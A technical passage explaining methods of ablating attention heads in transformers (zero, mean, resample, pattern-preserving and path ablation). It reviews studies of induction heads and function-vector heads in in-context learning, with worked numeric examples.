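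Many models add another bias after combining the heads. This bias belongs to the whole layer, so ablating a single head should not change it. Elhage and colleagues avoid handling biases separately by giving the residual stream an extra entry that always equals 1, which turns every bias into a row of weights. With W_V extended this way, zeroing the weights is again the same as zeroing the output.

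### Why the zero must go in before the output projection

In GPT-2 small, the code joins the heads' 64-column results, Z_1 to Z_12, into one table of 768 columns before multiplying by the output matrix. The product is still a sum with one term per head:

[Z_1, Z_2, …, Z_12] W_O = Z_1 W_O¹ + Z_2 W_O² + … + Z_12 W_O¹²

Here W_O¹ is the first block of 64 rows, and so on. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that setting Z_h to zero removes head h's entire term and leaves the other heads' terms unchanged. Zeroing only one column of Z_h removes one part of that term.

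Zeroing 64 columns of the *product* is a mistake. The product also has 768 columns, so the code runs without an error, but the first 64 don't belong to head 1 because every column contains a contribution from all 12 heads.

An example with two heads of width 1 shows the difference between zeroing a head before W_O and zeroing a column of the layer's output. Let the heads' values before W_O be Z_1 = 2 and Z_2 = 1, and let the rows of W_O be (1, 3) and (4, −1). Head 1 contributes 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6), head 2 contributes (4, −1), and the layer's output is their sum, (6, 5). Zeroing Z_1 leaves (4, −1), which is head 2's contribution. Zeroing the first column of the output instead leaves (0, 5), which removes 2 from head 1's contribution and 4 from head 2's but keeps the 6 that head 1 adds to the second column.

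A block of adjacent columns in the residual stream has no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices around it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, though the same 64 columns would then hold different numbers.

Huang found this mistake in existing code, where it produced effects almost uncorrelated with the correct ones. The fix is to intervene on the input to the output projection instead of its output. Huang's code tests that the intervention zeroes the requested columns of that input, leaves the others unchanged, and has no effect once switched off.

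Researchers disagree about whether "the output of a head" means Z_h or Z_h W_Oʰ. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses Z_h, partly because W_O can make the contributions of different heads cancel. The choice makes no difference to zero ablation, because zero times W_O is still zero. Cancellation does matter when interpreting the result. If one head adds 2 to a token's logit and another subtracts 2, their net contribution is zero, but removing either one shifts the logit by 2.

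In some newer models, several heads share the same key and value weights. Zeroing the shared W_V disables all of them, while zeroing Z_h disables only one.

### Layer normalization

In the worked example, removing one head left the contributions of the others unchanged. This is not true of most real models, because they use layer normalization. Before each layer and before the unembedding, layer normalization takes the stream vector at each position, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division can be folded into neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so ablating one head changes the size of every other contribution.

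Suppose that, after the mean is subtracted, head 1's output in the worked example is a vector of length 3, and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. Removing head 1 reduces the length of the total from 5 to 4, and the standard deviation falls in proportion, so the remaining terms come out 5/4 as large as before. The logits after the ablation are then (1.25, 2.5, 0) instead of (1, 2, 0), and the loss is 1.564 nats instead of 1.408. About a tenth of the measured effect now comes from rescaling terms that the researcher did not intend to change.

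Rescaling can also shrink the other terms. Some heads seem to delete information by writing its negative, and removing such a head can make the stream vector longer, which increases the divisor. In a model with several layers, rescaling happens at the input of every later layer. A researcher can prevent these changes in scale by saving the divisors from the intact run and reusing them. This isolates the head's own term, but the result no longer shows what the model would do without the head.

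### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Ablating a head in an early layer also changes the input of later heads, which can change where they attend. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with this. In full ablation, the second run sets the head's output to zero and recomputes everything downstream, including the queries, keys and values of later heads.

Pattern-preserving ablation changes less:

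1. Run the intact model and save the attention patterns of all heads.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and make every head use its saved pattern.

Later heads then attend exactly where they did before, and only the values they move can change. The method works because a head computes its attention pattern and its values with separate weights.

The two methods can give opposite answers about a previous-token head. Take a two-layer model that contains only the minimal induction circuit. Let A₁ and P be the attention pattern and OV matrix of the previous-token head, and A₂ and V those of the induction head. Leaving layer normalization aside, the logits are

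x W_U + A₁ x P W_U + A₂ x V W_U + A₂ A₁ x P V W_U

The first term is the direct path. The second is the previous-token head's direct effect on the logits. The third is the induction head's copying. The fourth is the V-composition term, in which the induction head passes on what the previous-token head wrote. The previous-token head also acts through K-composition. This influence has no term of its own because it is contained in A₂, which depends on A₁ x P.

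In the earlier example, "red fox ran home . red", the induction head's score for "fox" was 5 and its other scores were 0. Suppose the head's OV circuit adds 6 to a token's logit when the head puts all its weight on that token. In the intact model, the head puts 97% of its weight on "fox", which adds 5.8 to the logit of "fox".

Fully ablating the previous-token head removes the second and fourth terms and the match between the two occurrences of "red". All six scores become 0, so the induction head puts 17% of its weight on each position. It adds only 1.0 to the logit of "fox" and 2.0 to the logit of "red", which occurs twice. The model can no longer do induction, even though the induction head itself was not ablated.

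Pattern-preserving ablation removes the second and fourth terms but leaves A₂ as it was, so the third term doesn't change and the induction head still adds 5.8 to the logit of "fox". At the last position, the second term carries information about the full stop, and the fourth mostly carries information that "red" came before "fox". Predicting "fox" requires neither, so the loss may hardly change. It may even fall if the two terms were adding noise. Someone who used only this method could conclude that the previous-token head did nothing, even though the circuit cannot work without it.

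The result also depends on the positions at which the head is zeroed. The induction head finds "fox" using what the previous-token head wrote at position 2. If a researcher zeroed the previous-token head only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction, that information would remain even if all attention patterns were recomputed.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares pattern-preserving ablation in a trained model with the reverse method, which holds the second layer's values fixed and lets its patterns change. With the values fixed, head 2 of the first layer was an important previous-token head for many second-layer heads. That head and one second-layer head were enough for 90% performance with all other heads removed. With the patterns fixed, removing head 2 improved performance, as did removing heads 1 and 5. The paper's explanation is that previous-token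 heads may sometimes interfere with the network through V-composition.

Full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation give exactly the same results for a head in the last layer, because it has no later attention patterns to affect. Olsson and colleagues publish only pattern-preserving results, but the induction heads in their attention-only models formed in the last layer, so full ablation of those heads would have given the same numbers. The choice of method could change the results for the previous-token heads in earlier layers.

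Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) report in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* that the two methods gave similar results. They ablated heads one at a time in one- and two-layer versions of GPT-2 and in three Pythia models, which are open models with public training checkpoints. They then measured how well each model's word probabilities predicted people's reading times. The similar results are weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable. The methods cannot differ in the one-layer model, and reading times over ordinary text depend on much more than induction. The ablation effects also had no significant relationship with the heads' induction scores after correction for multiple tests. If most of the effects were small, the two methods would give similar results whatever role the attention patterns played.

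### Removing paths instead of heads

Elhage and colleagues used another kind of ablation to check whether V-composition mattered in their two-layer model. No single pair of heads seemed to compose strongly in this way, but many weak pairs could still matter together. Ordinary ablation cannot test this, because the code never computes a pair term separately, so there is nothing to set to zero. Running the expanded equation term by term would be very slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models. They instead remove all paths of a given length at once:

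1. Run the model and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 as often as needed.

In step 2, the stream holds only the embeddings throughout, so every path through one or more heads is gone. The saved outputs are what each head would write if its values came from the embeddings alone. Adding these outputs in step 3 restores the paths through exactly one head, but paths through two or more are still missing. Each repetition restores paths one head longer than those restored before.

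Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, a first-layer head writes twice its input, and a second-layer head writes three times its input. In the intact model, the first head adds 2 and the second adds 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, for a total of 12. In step 2, the total stays at 1, and the saved outputs are 2 and 3. Step 3 gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and saves new outputs of 2 and 9. Repeating step 3 once gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, the same total as the intact model. The increase from 6 to 12 is the contribution of the path through both heads, 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

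In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, restoring the paths that run through two heads in sequence lowered the loss only slightly. Most of the heads' contribution came from paths through a single head, and most of that came from heads in the second layer.

The first layer can still matter, because every run uses attention patterns saved from the intact model. The second-layer heads therefore attend where the first layer directed them, even when the first-layer outputs are missing. The method counts successful induction as a path through the induction head alone, so the previous-token head gets no credit. Elhage and colleagues state that their result gives no information about Q- or K-composition, and they suggest that variants of the algorithm could isolate these.

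### Ablations that change only the attention pattern

Some experiments called ablations keep the head's output and change only where the head attends. Li and colleagues, for example, forced heads in their bracket models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Such a head still writes to the residual stream, but what it writes is an average over many positions. Other researchers block individual links by setting the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The blocked weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1.

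Applied to the induction head in the "red fox" example, these operations have quite different results:

| Operation | Weight on "fox" | Added to logit of "fox" | Added to logit of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Uniform attention | 17% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Blocked link to "fox" | 0% | 0 | 2.4 |
| Zeroed output | 97%, with no effect | 0 | 0 |

Blocking the link does more harm here than removing the head, because the head then attends elsewhere and promotes a wrong token. A drop in performance after blocking a link can therefore come from both losing useful information and adding misleading information.

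Blocking links has the advantage of testing a narrower claim than removing the head does. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used both methods on Llama-3-8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. One task was to tell repeating strings such as "Q A Q A" from random letters after seeing ten labelled examples. The intact model got 91.3% right. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered this to 59.7%. Blocking only those heads' links to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one lowered it to 65.3%. Blocking those links alone therefore produced about four fifths of the drop, which supports the idea that these heads mattered because of their induction pattern. The comparison isn't exact, because Crosbie and Shutova removed heads by substituting their average output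 instead of zero.

Changing a head's query or key weights also alters its attention pattern. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the smallest Pythia model tells apart different meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". One head put an average of 0.76 of its attention weight on the word that settled the meaning. Their "zero-ablation" sets a head's query and key weights to zero but leaves its OV circuit unchanged. Without query and key biases, all attention scores would then be 0 and the head would attend uniformly. In "She liked the marinated lamb", with one token per word, "lamb" would still put 20% of its attention weight on "marinated", so the head would still pass on some of that word's information. In another version, they restored the head's query and key weights from early in training, which replaces its mature pattern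 with an immature one.

A paper's wording can make zero ablation sound like a change to the attention pattern, or the reverse. Aoyama and Wilcox, for example, use ordinary zero ablation but describe it as zeroing a head's attention weights. If all the weights are zero and nothing rescales them to sum to 1, the head's output is zero too.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, describe multiplying a head's query, key, value or output weights by a very small number. They call this "Undifferentiated Attention", but the name fits only some of these choices. Shrinking the query or key weights flattens the attention pattern without scaling down the head's output, whereas shrinking the value or output weights reduces that output to nearly zero. When they ablated one head of a 7-billion-parameter model in this way, the share of "unknown"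 answers fell from 66% to 41%. If they shrank only the query weights, this drop shows that where the head attended mattered, but if they shrank the output weights, it shows that the model depended on something in the head's output, possibly including a constant unrelated to where the head attended.

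## What did ablation show about induction heads in small models?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used head ablation to test their proposal that induction heads, which copy repeated text, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The proposal was ambitious because copying repeated text is a narrow skill. Their study set the example for later work on attention heads, partly because it presented ablation alongside weaker kinds of evidence for the same claim.

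"In-context learning" most often means few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. It can also mean that loss falls as a text goes on. Olsson and colleagues chose the second meaning because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Their in-context learning score is the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. By the 50th token, the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token text. A score of 0.4 nats means the model's typical probability for the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

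### The models and the measurements

The study covered 34 transformers, each trained once. Most of the ablation evidence comes from two series of small models (one to six layers), one with MLPs and one without. Every small model had 12 heads per layer and was trained on about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each, so they could follow individual heads through training. They also studied six larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but with only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. The remaining models had different training data or a modified architecture.

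The 50,000 ablations were all on small models. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the loss on the same 10,000 texts at each snapshot. A six-layer model has 72 heads, so covering all 200 snapshots takes 14,400 ablations. Because they removed every head, they could compare each induction head with every other head in the same model.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identified induction heads by scoring each head on prefix matching and copying, using random tokens. The prefix-matching test repeated a block of 25 tokens four times and recorded where each head attended. The copying test measured how much of a head's direct increase in logits went to the token it attended to. Neither score used the ablation results, so a head could count as an induction head even if ablating it made no difference.

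### Evidence from training

In every model with at least two layers, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed roughly constant. In the small models, this happened between 1 and 3 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues call this transition the phase change, and it is visible as a small bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models never developed induction heads, and their score never rose much.

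The two sharp changes are unlikely to have coincided in so many models by chance, but they could have a common cause. For example, the phase change may be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. That would allow induction heads to form, but it would also allow other mechanisms that combine heads, which could account for some of the improvement. The coincidence is also weaker evidence in the larger models because there are so few snapshots.

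To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head h mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

new k_j = s_h k_j + (1 − s_h) k_{j−1}

The model learns the mixing weight s_h, which lies between 0 and 1. In the "red fox" example, when s_h is below 1, the key at "fox" includes part of the key for "red". A later "red" can then match the key at "fox" without a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction.

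With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual, as predicted if induction heads cause the jump. This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the keys and this affected whether and when the jump occurred. It still doesn't isolate induction heads, since smeared keys help any head that can use information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, but accept that larger models may have others.

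### Evidence from removing heads

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing them at any point from the start of the phase change to the end of training lowered the in-context learning score.

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of their own evidence. In each cell of the table below, the first grade is for the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, and the second is for the claim that they contribute *most* of it.

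| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score rise together | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
| Smeared keys | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| Head ablation | strong / strong | strong / medium | no grade |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls ablations "by far our strongest evidence" for the models that were ablated. An ablation compares a trained model with the same model minus one head, on the same texts. Whatever made the head and in-context learning appear together during training affected both versions equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

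Another advantage of attention-only models is that all their in-context learning must come through attention heads, because the direct path can't use earlier text. The heads' contributions to the logits also roughly add up when the attention patterns stay fixed. Besides induction heads, the only other possible source of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues could think of in the two-layer model was ordinary copying heads. But one-layer models also have copying heads and don't show the jump.

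MLPs weaken this argument because they can combine information from several heads. Removing a head may change an MLP's input enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role in the behaviour. Conversely, an MLP may need information that either of two heads can supply, so removing one does little. For this reason, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads contribute most of the in-context learning as only "medium" for small models with MLPs.

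### Why removing other heads raised the score

Removing most of the heads other than induction heads in the attention-only models seemed to raise the in-context learning score, probably because a model relies more on the earlier text when its general language prediction is damaged.

The result for induction heads is more convincing because general damage tended to raise the score in these models. The drop after removing induction heads therefore needs a more specific explanation.

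"Almost all" also isn't an ordinary percentage, because the effects of removing individual heads can add up to more than the whole score. Suppose the intact model scores 0.4, and removing one induction head lowers the score by 0.3, while removing a second one instead lowers it by 0.25. Together these effects come to 0.55. This is possible because other heads lower the score, and because effects on loss aren't additive. The ablations show which heads the score depends on, but they don't divide it into separate shares for each head.

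### Does removing a head undo the phase change?

The in-context learning score reduces a model's behaviour to two positions in the text. Olsson and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, which asks whether removing a head reverses the particular changes that took place during the phase change:

1. Choose one random token from each of the 10,000 texts, and record the model's loss on each at the start and end of the phase change.
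2. Subtract the starting losses from the final ones. Scale the resulting list of 10,000 numbers to length 1. This is the "before-and-after" vector.
3. Remove a head from a snapshot of the model, and record how much the loss on each of the same tokens changes.
4. Take the dot product of the two lists.

A negative result means that removing the head tends to undo what the model learned in the phase change. Induction heads gave negative results.

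The method detected two changes in the model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter*. During the phase change, the model became much better at completing "Durs" with "leys", which it had already seen in the text. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Both changes are what one would expect from induction heads.

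Suppose there are three tokens, and the phase change lowers the loss on "leys" by 2 nats, raises it on "Potter" by 1, and doesn't change it on an unrelated token. Scaled to unit length, the before-and-after vector is (−0.89, 0.45, 0). If removing a head changes the three losses by +1.5, −0.5 and +0.1, the dot product is −1.57. If removing another head raises all three losses by 0.5, the dot product is only −0.22, because most of this increase is unrelated to the phase change.

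However, general damage to the model can still distort this measure. A head whose removal raised all three losses by 5 nats would score −2.24, a stronger result than the head that actually reverses the change. It is safest to use this comparison together with the in-context learning score.

There were also exceptions, which Olsson and colleagues list as unexplained:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, one head developed in the second half of training that was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.
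- In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the others.
- In the four-layer model with MLPs, the ablation effects lacked the sharp peaks of the other models.

Removing every head was worthwhile because removing only those with high induction scores would have missed the first case, and relying on the scores alone would have led to misjudging the second.

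### What the study left open

Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate heads in their full-scale models. Their argument for those models relies on correlation, examples of individual heads, and how closely the training measurements resemble those of small models. They think the strongest alternative is that large models, which have many more heads, form other mechanisms during the phase change that together contribute more than the induction heads do.

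The main results also come only from pattern-preserving ablation. As noted earlier, that doesn't matter for the induction heads in the attention-only models. But in the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of the induction heads form in the second-to-last layer. Fully ablating those heads could also change where the last layer's heads attend, so the effects might be different.

The largest gap concerns how in-context learning is defined. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have nearly the same score, about 0.4 nats. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The score doesn't capture this early gain because it starts at the 50th token. Changing the two token positions that the score compares made little difference to the overall results. The score therefore doesn't measure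 what makes large models so much better at using a short prompt.

### Removing induction heads in few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot learning directly, in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ablated the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, and for comparison the same number of random heads in the same layers. In the repeated-letter task described earlier, with ten examples, this is how accuracy changed:

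| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. In another task, the models labeled word pairs by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal, with no identical earlier pair to copy from. With five examples, removing induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 82.1%. Induction heads therefore seem to help even when earlier pairs match only by category.

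For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with none. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective, removing induction heads from Llama cut this benefit by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads. On film-review sentiment, it cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate-speech detection was the only one of these tasks where removing induction heads from Llama didn't reduce the benefit considerably more than removing random heads did.

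These results seem to extend the claim to few-shot learning in large models. But Crosbie and Shutova point out that disabling one part of a model can't show that it is the only part that matters. They also chose heads by attention score alone, so the heads they removed may have had other functions.

### A rival kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, investigated this possibility by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads. A function-vector head carries information about which task the prompt demonstrates. To find such heads, they did roughly the reverse of an ablation:

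1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1. Measure how much this helps the model give the right answer.

If the average output helps even though the examples are now useless, that output must contain information about the task. The head's score is its average effect over many tasks.

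Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating induction heads can therefore easily include heads that also act partly as function-vector heads.

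They did not account for this problem in their first ablations. They ranked heads by each score, removed the top 1% to 20% by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, consistent with Crosbie and Shutova's results, but removing function-vector heads lowered it even more.

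They then removed induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Zero ablation gave the same overall pattern.

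### How the measure changes the verdict

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations using Olsson and colleagues' measure, which they call the token-loss difference to avoid confusion with few-shot learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect on this measure than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models got bigger. Two researchers could therefore run identical ablations on the same model and reach opposite conclusions about which heads drive "in-context learning", only because they used the term differently.

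An example suggests why. Take the prompt "hot cold, tall short, big", where the right continuation is "small". An induction head finds no earlier "big". If it matches loosely, it may attend to the word after "tall" and promote "short", which is wrong. Identifying the task as giving opposites helps here. In the middle of a long article, however, names and phrases recur, so copying helps predict many tokens, and there may be no single task to identify.

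The choice of measure can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also used few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to heads with both functions. The tasks may also matter, because copying the right label is enough when the answer is always a label that already occurs in the prompt, such as "Foo" or "Bar". Crosbie and Shutova found that blocking the induction links alone caused most of the damage in Llama, which suggests that induction itself was important. But in the letter tasks, many of those links led to labels, and a function-vector head might need the same links to identify the task.

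The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends on random tokens, so the function-vector score is probably better at finding heads that matter for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using different tasks for scoring and evaluation, but didn't remove it. The strongest part of their evidence is therefore that removing induction heads from the larger models had no more effect than removing random heads, because this result doesn't depend on how they chose the function-vector heads.

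Despite that result, induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them started out with high induction scores that later declined, but no induction head started out as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test this, because the model may no longer need induction heads even if they helped it learn. A test would have to suppress induction heads during training.

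*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later found the same split in three more models: an ordinary baseline, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. When a larger share of heads was removed, the depth-grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the baseline did, on both measures. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore varies with its architecture and training as well as its size.

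Yin and Steinhardt tested only models with MLPs, so their results don't overturn the original finding for small attention-only models. The results for small models with MLPs are harder to reconcile with it. In models below 160 million parameters, removing induction heads or function-vector heads had no significant effect on the token-loss difference compared with removing random heads. This could be because the study spared the induction heads with the highest function-vector scores, or because it replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros and let later attention patterns change. The models themselves could also differ. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right, so the "strong" grade for small models with MLPs is less secure than it looked in 2022.

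### Checking the attention score in a 14-million-parameter model

Most of the later studies used attention scores to choose which heads to remove. That saves a lot of computing, but it only works if the score predicts well what a head contributes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) checked this for one head in Pythia-14M, which has six layers with four heads each.

In their main experiment, they estimated which training samples did most to strengthen an induction head, then retrained small Pythia models with those samples either left out or repeated. Leaving them out delayed the head's formation and repeating them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had little effect. A version of the in-context learning score shifted in the same direction.

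Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they allow for hidden confounders. The influential samples were mostly very repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. Changing how much of this material a model trains on could affect any part of the model that uses repetition, not just induction heads. The experiment is therefore closer to smeared keys than to ablation as evidence about a particular head.

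Chen and colleagues used a more direct test to check the attention score. They built texts from a random opening, three random tokens A B C, a gap, and then A B again, so that the model had to use the earlier text to predict C. At many points in training, they recorded C's logit with the head intact and with its output set to zero. If the logit fell from 9 to 6, for example, the head's contribution was 3. They calculated the head's prefix-matching score separately.

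The head's attention pattern and the effect of removing the head grew stronger in the same period of training. This timing is informative because a head could in principle learn to attend to the right token before it learned to write anything helpful. Across training runs, the stronger the attention pattern was, the more removing the head harmed the prediction.

However, Chen and colleagues followed only one head, which they had already identified as the main induction head, on texts designed for induction. Their results show that its score tracked its effect over time, but not that the head with the highest score in a model always has the largest effect. Score and effect may also match less closely in bigger models. In Pythia-14M, changing the training data shifted the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, some induction heads became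 much weaker while others became stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26. Testing whether the score also ranks heads correctly would require ablating all of them, as Olsson and colleagues did, and comparing each head's effect with its score.

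## What should replace the output that is removed?

Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later heads and MLPs, which were trained with that output in the residual stream and may never have received an input without it. If zeroing the head raises the loss, the model may have lost information it needed, or later components may have responded badly to an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike any in training. *Marginals Before Conditionals* gives this warning about its own zero ablations and recommends a gentler replacement, such as the head's average output, for more faithful estimates.

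### A constant part and a varying part

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on text x can be written as h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts and δ(x) is the difference from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces h(x) with μ, so it removes only δ(x).

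Only δ(x) can carry information about the particular text, because μ is the same for every text, but the model can still depend on μ. In the extreme case, a head always writes the same vector, which adds 10 to one entry of the stream. Other components add 1 to that entry if the next token should be B, and subtract 1 if it should be C. A neuron in a later MLP has learned to offset the head's contribution by subtracting 10 from the entry. It then turns any negative result into 0 and adds three times the final value to B's logit. C's logit is always 1.5.

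| Right answer | Entry, intact | Logits for B, C | Entry, head zeroed | Logits for B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11 | 3, 1.5 | 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| C | 9 | 0, 1.5 | −1 | 0, 1.5 |

The intact model has a loss of 0.20 nats in both cases. Zeroing the head stops the neuron from firing, and the model then always favours C. If B and C are equally common, the average loss rises to 0.95 nats. Mean ablation replaces the head's output of 10 with its mean, which is also 10, so the loss stays at 0.20 nats.

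Both results are correct. Deleting the head would damage this model, even though the head carries no information about the text. It would be wrong to conclude from the zero ablation that the head helps the model choose between B and C.

Bhargav and Gu (2024) chose mean ablation for this reason in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of vectors, each equal to a fixed multiple of the one before plus a fixed vector. The heads in the middle layer had almost no direct effect on the model's output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that the heads' outputs did not depend much on the input. But the test shows only that the model's accuracy hardly depends on the variation in those outputs. The variation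 could be large and still have no effect on later layers. The test also can't show whether accuracy depends on the average output, because mean ablation leaves that in place.

### Five replacements

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common methods in a single notation. Let M(x) be the model's prediction on text x, and M(x, a) its prediction when a researcher sets the head's output to a. Let X′ be a text drawn at random from the dataset, independently of x, and let E be an average over the dataset.

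| Ablation | Ablated prediction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | How well does the model predict if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean | M(x, E[h(X′)]) | How much does the model need the head's output to vary between texts? |
| Resample | M(x, h(X′)) | How well does the model predict if the head's output belongs to another text? |
| Counterfactual | M(x, h(π(x))) | How much does the model need the feature that π changes? |
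| Optimal | M(x, a*) | How well could the model predict if the head's output were the same for every text? |

In counterfactual ablation, π turns each text into a closely matched one that lacks the feature under study. In optimal ablation, a* is the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Li and Janson use KL divergence for L, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. It is 0 when they agree and positive otherwise, so a head that normally makes predictions worse also gets a positive score, even though removing it would lower the ordinary loss.

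### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information that the head's real output carried about the text. Spoofing inserts false information. The model may then treat the text as a different one, or the false information may conflict with the output of other components, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

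In a small example adapted from one of theirs, one head alone determines whether the model predicts B or C. The head puts B's logit 4 above C's on half the texts and 4 below on the other half, so the intact model always gives one of the two tokens a probability of 98.2%. Replacing the head's output with 0, which is also its mean, gives each token a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. Resampling draws the right value half the time, and the divergence is then 0. The rest of the time, the model gives 98.2% to the other token, and the divergence is 3.86 nats. The average for resampling is 1.93 nats, over three times the figure for the constant, although both replacements delete the same information.

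Resampling has the advantage of inserting a vector that the head actually produces. But in the "red fox ran home . red" example, the replacement for an induction head's output might come from a text in which "piano" was due to repeat. This would remove the evidence for "fox" and add false evidence for "piano", and the loss alone could not separate the two effects.

Mean ablation avoids such specific falsehoods, but the average may be a value that the head never produces. Suppose a head writes 10 for "yes" on 60% of texts and 0 for "no" on the rest, and a later neuron switches on above 5. The average is 6, so mean ablation switches the neuron on for every text, as if the head had always written "yes". If the neuron switched on gradually, a constant near 5 could leave it half on and make the model's prediction less confident. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the loss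 is squared error and the prediction depends linearly on the head's output, with coefficients unrelated to that output. Neither condition usually holds in a language model.

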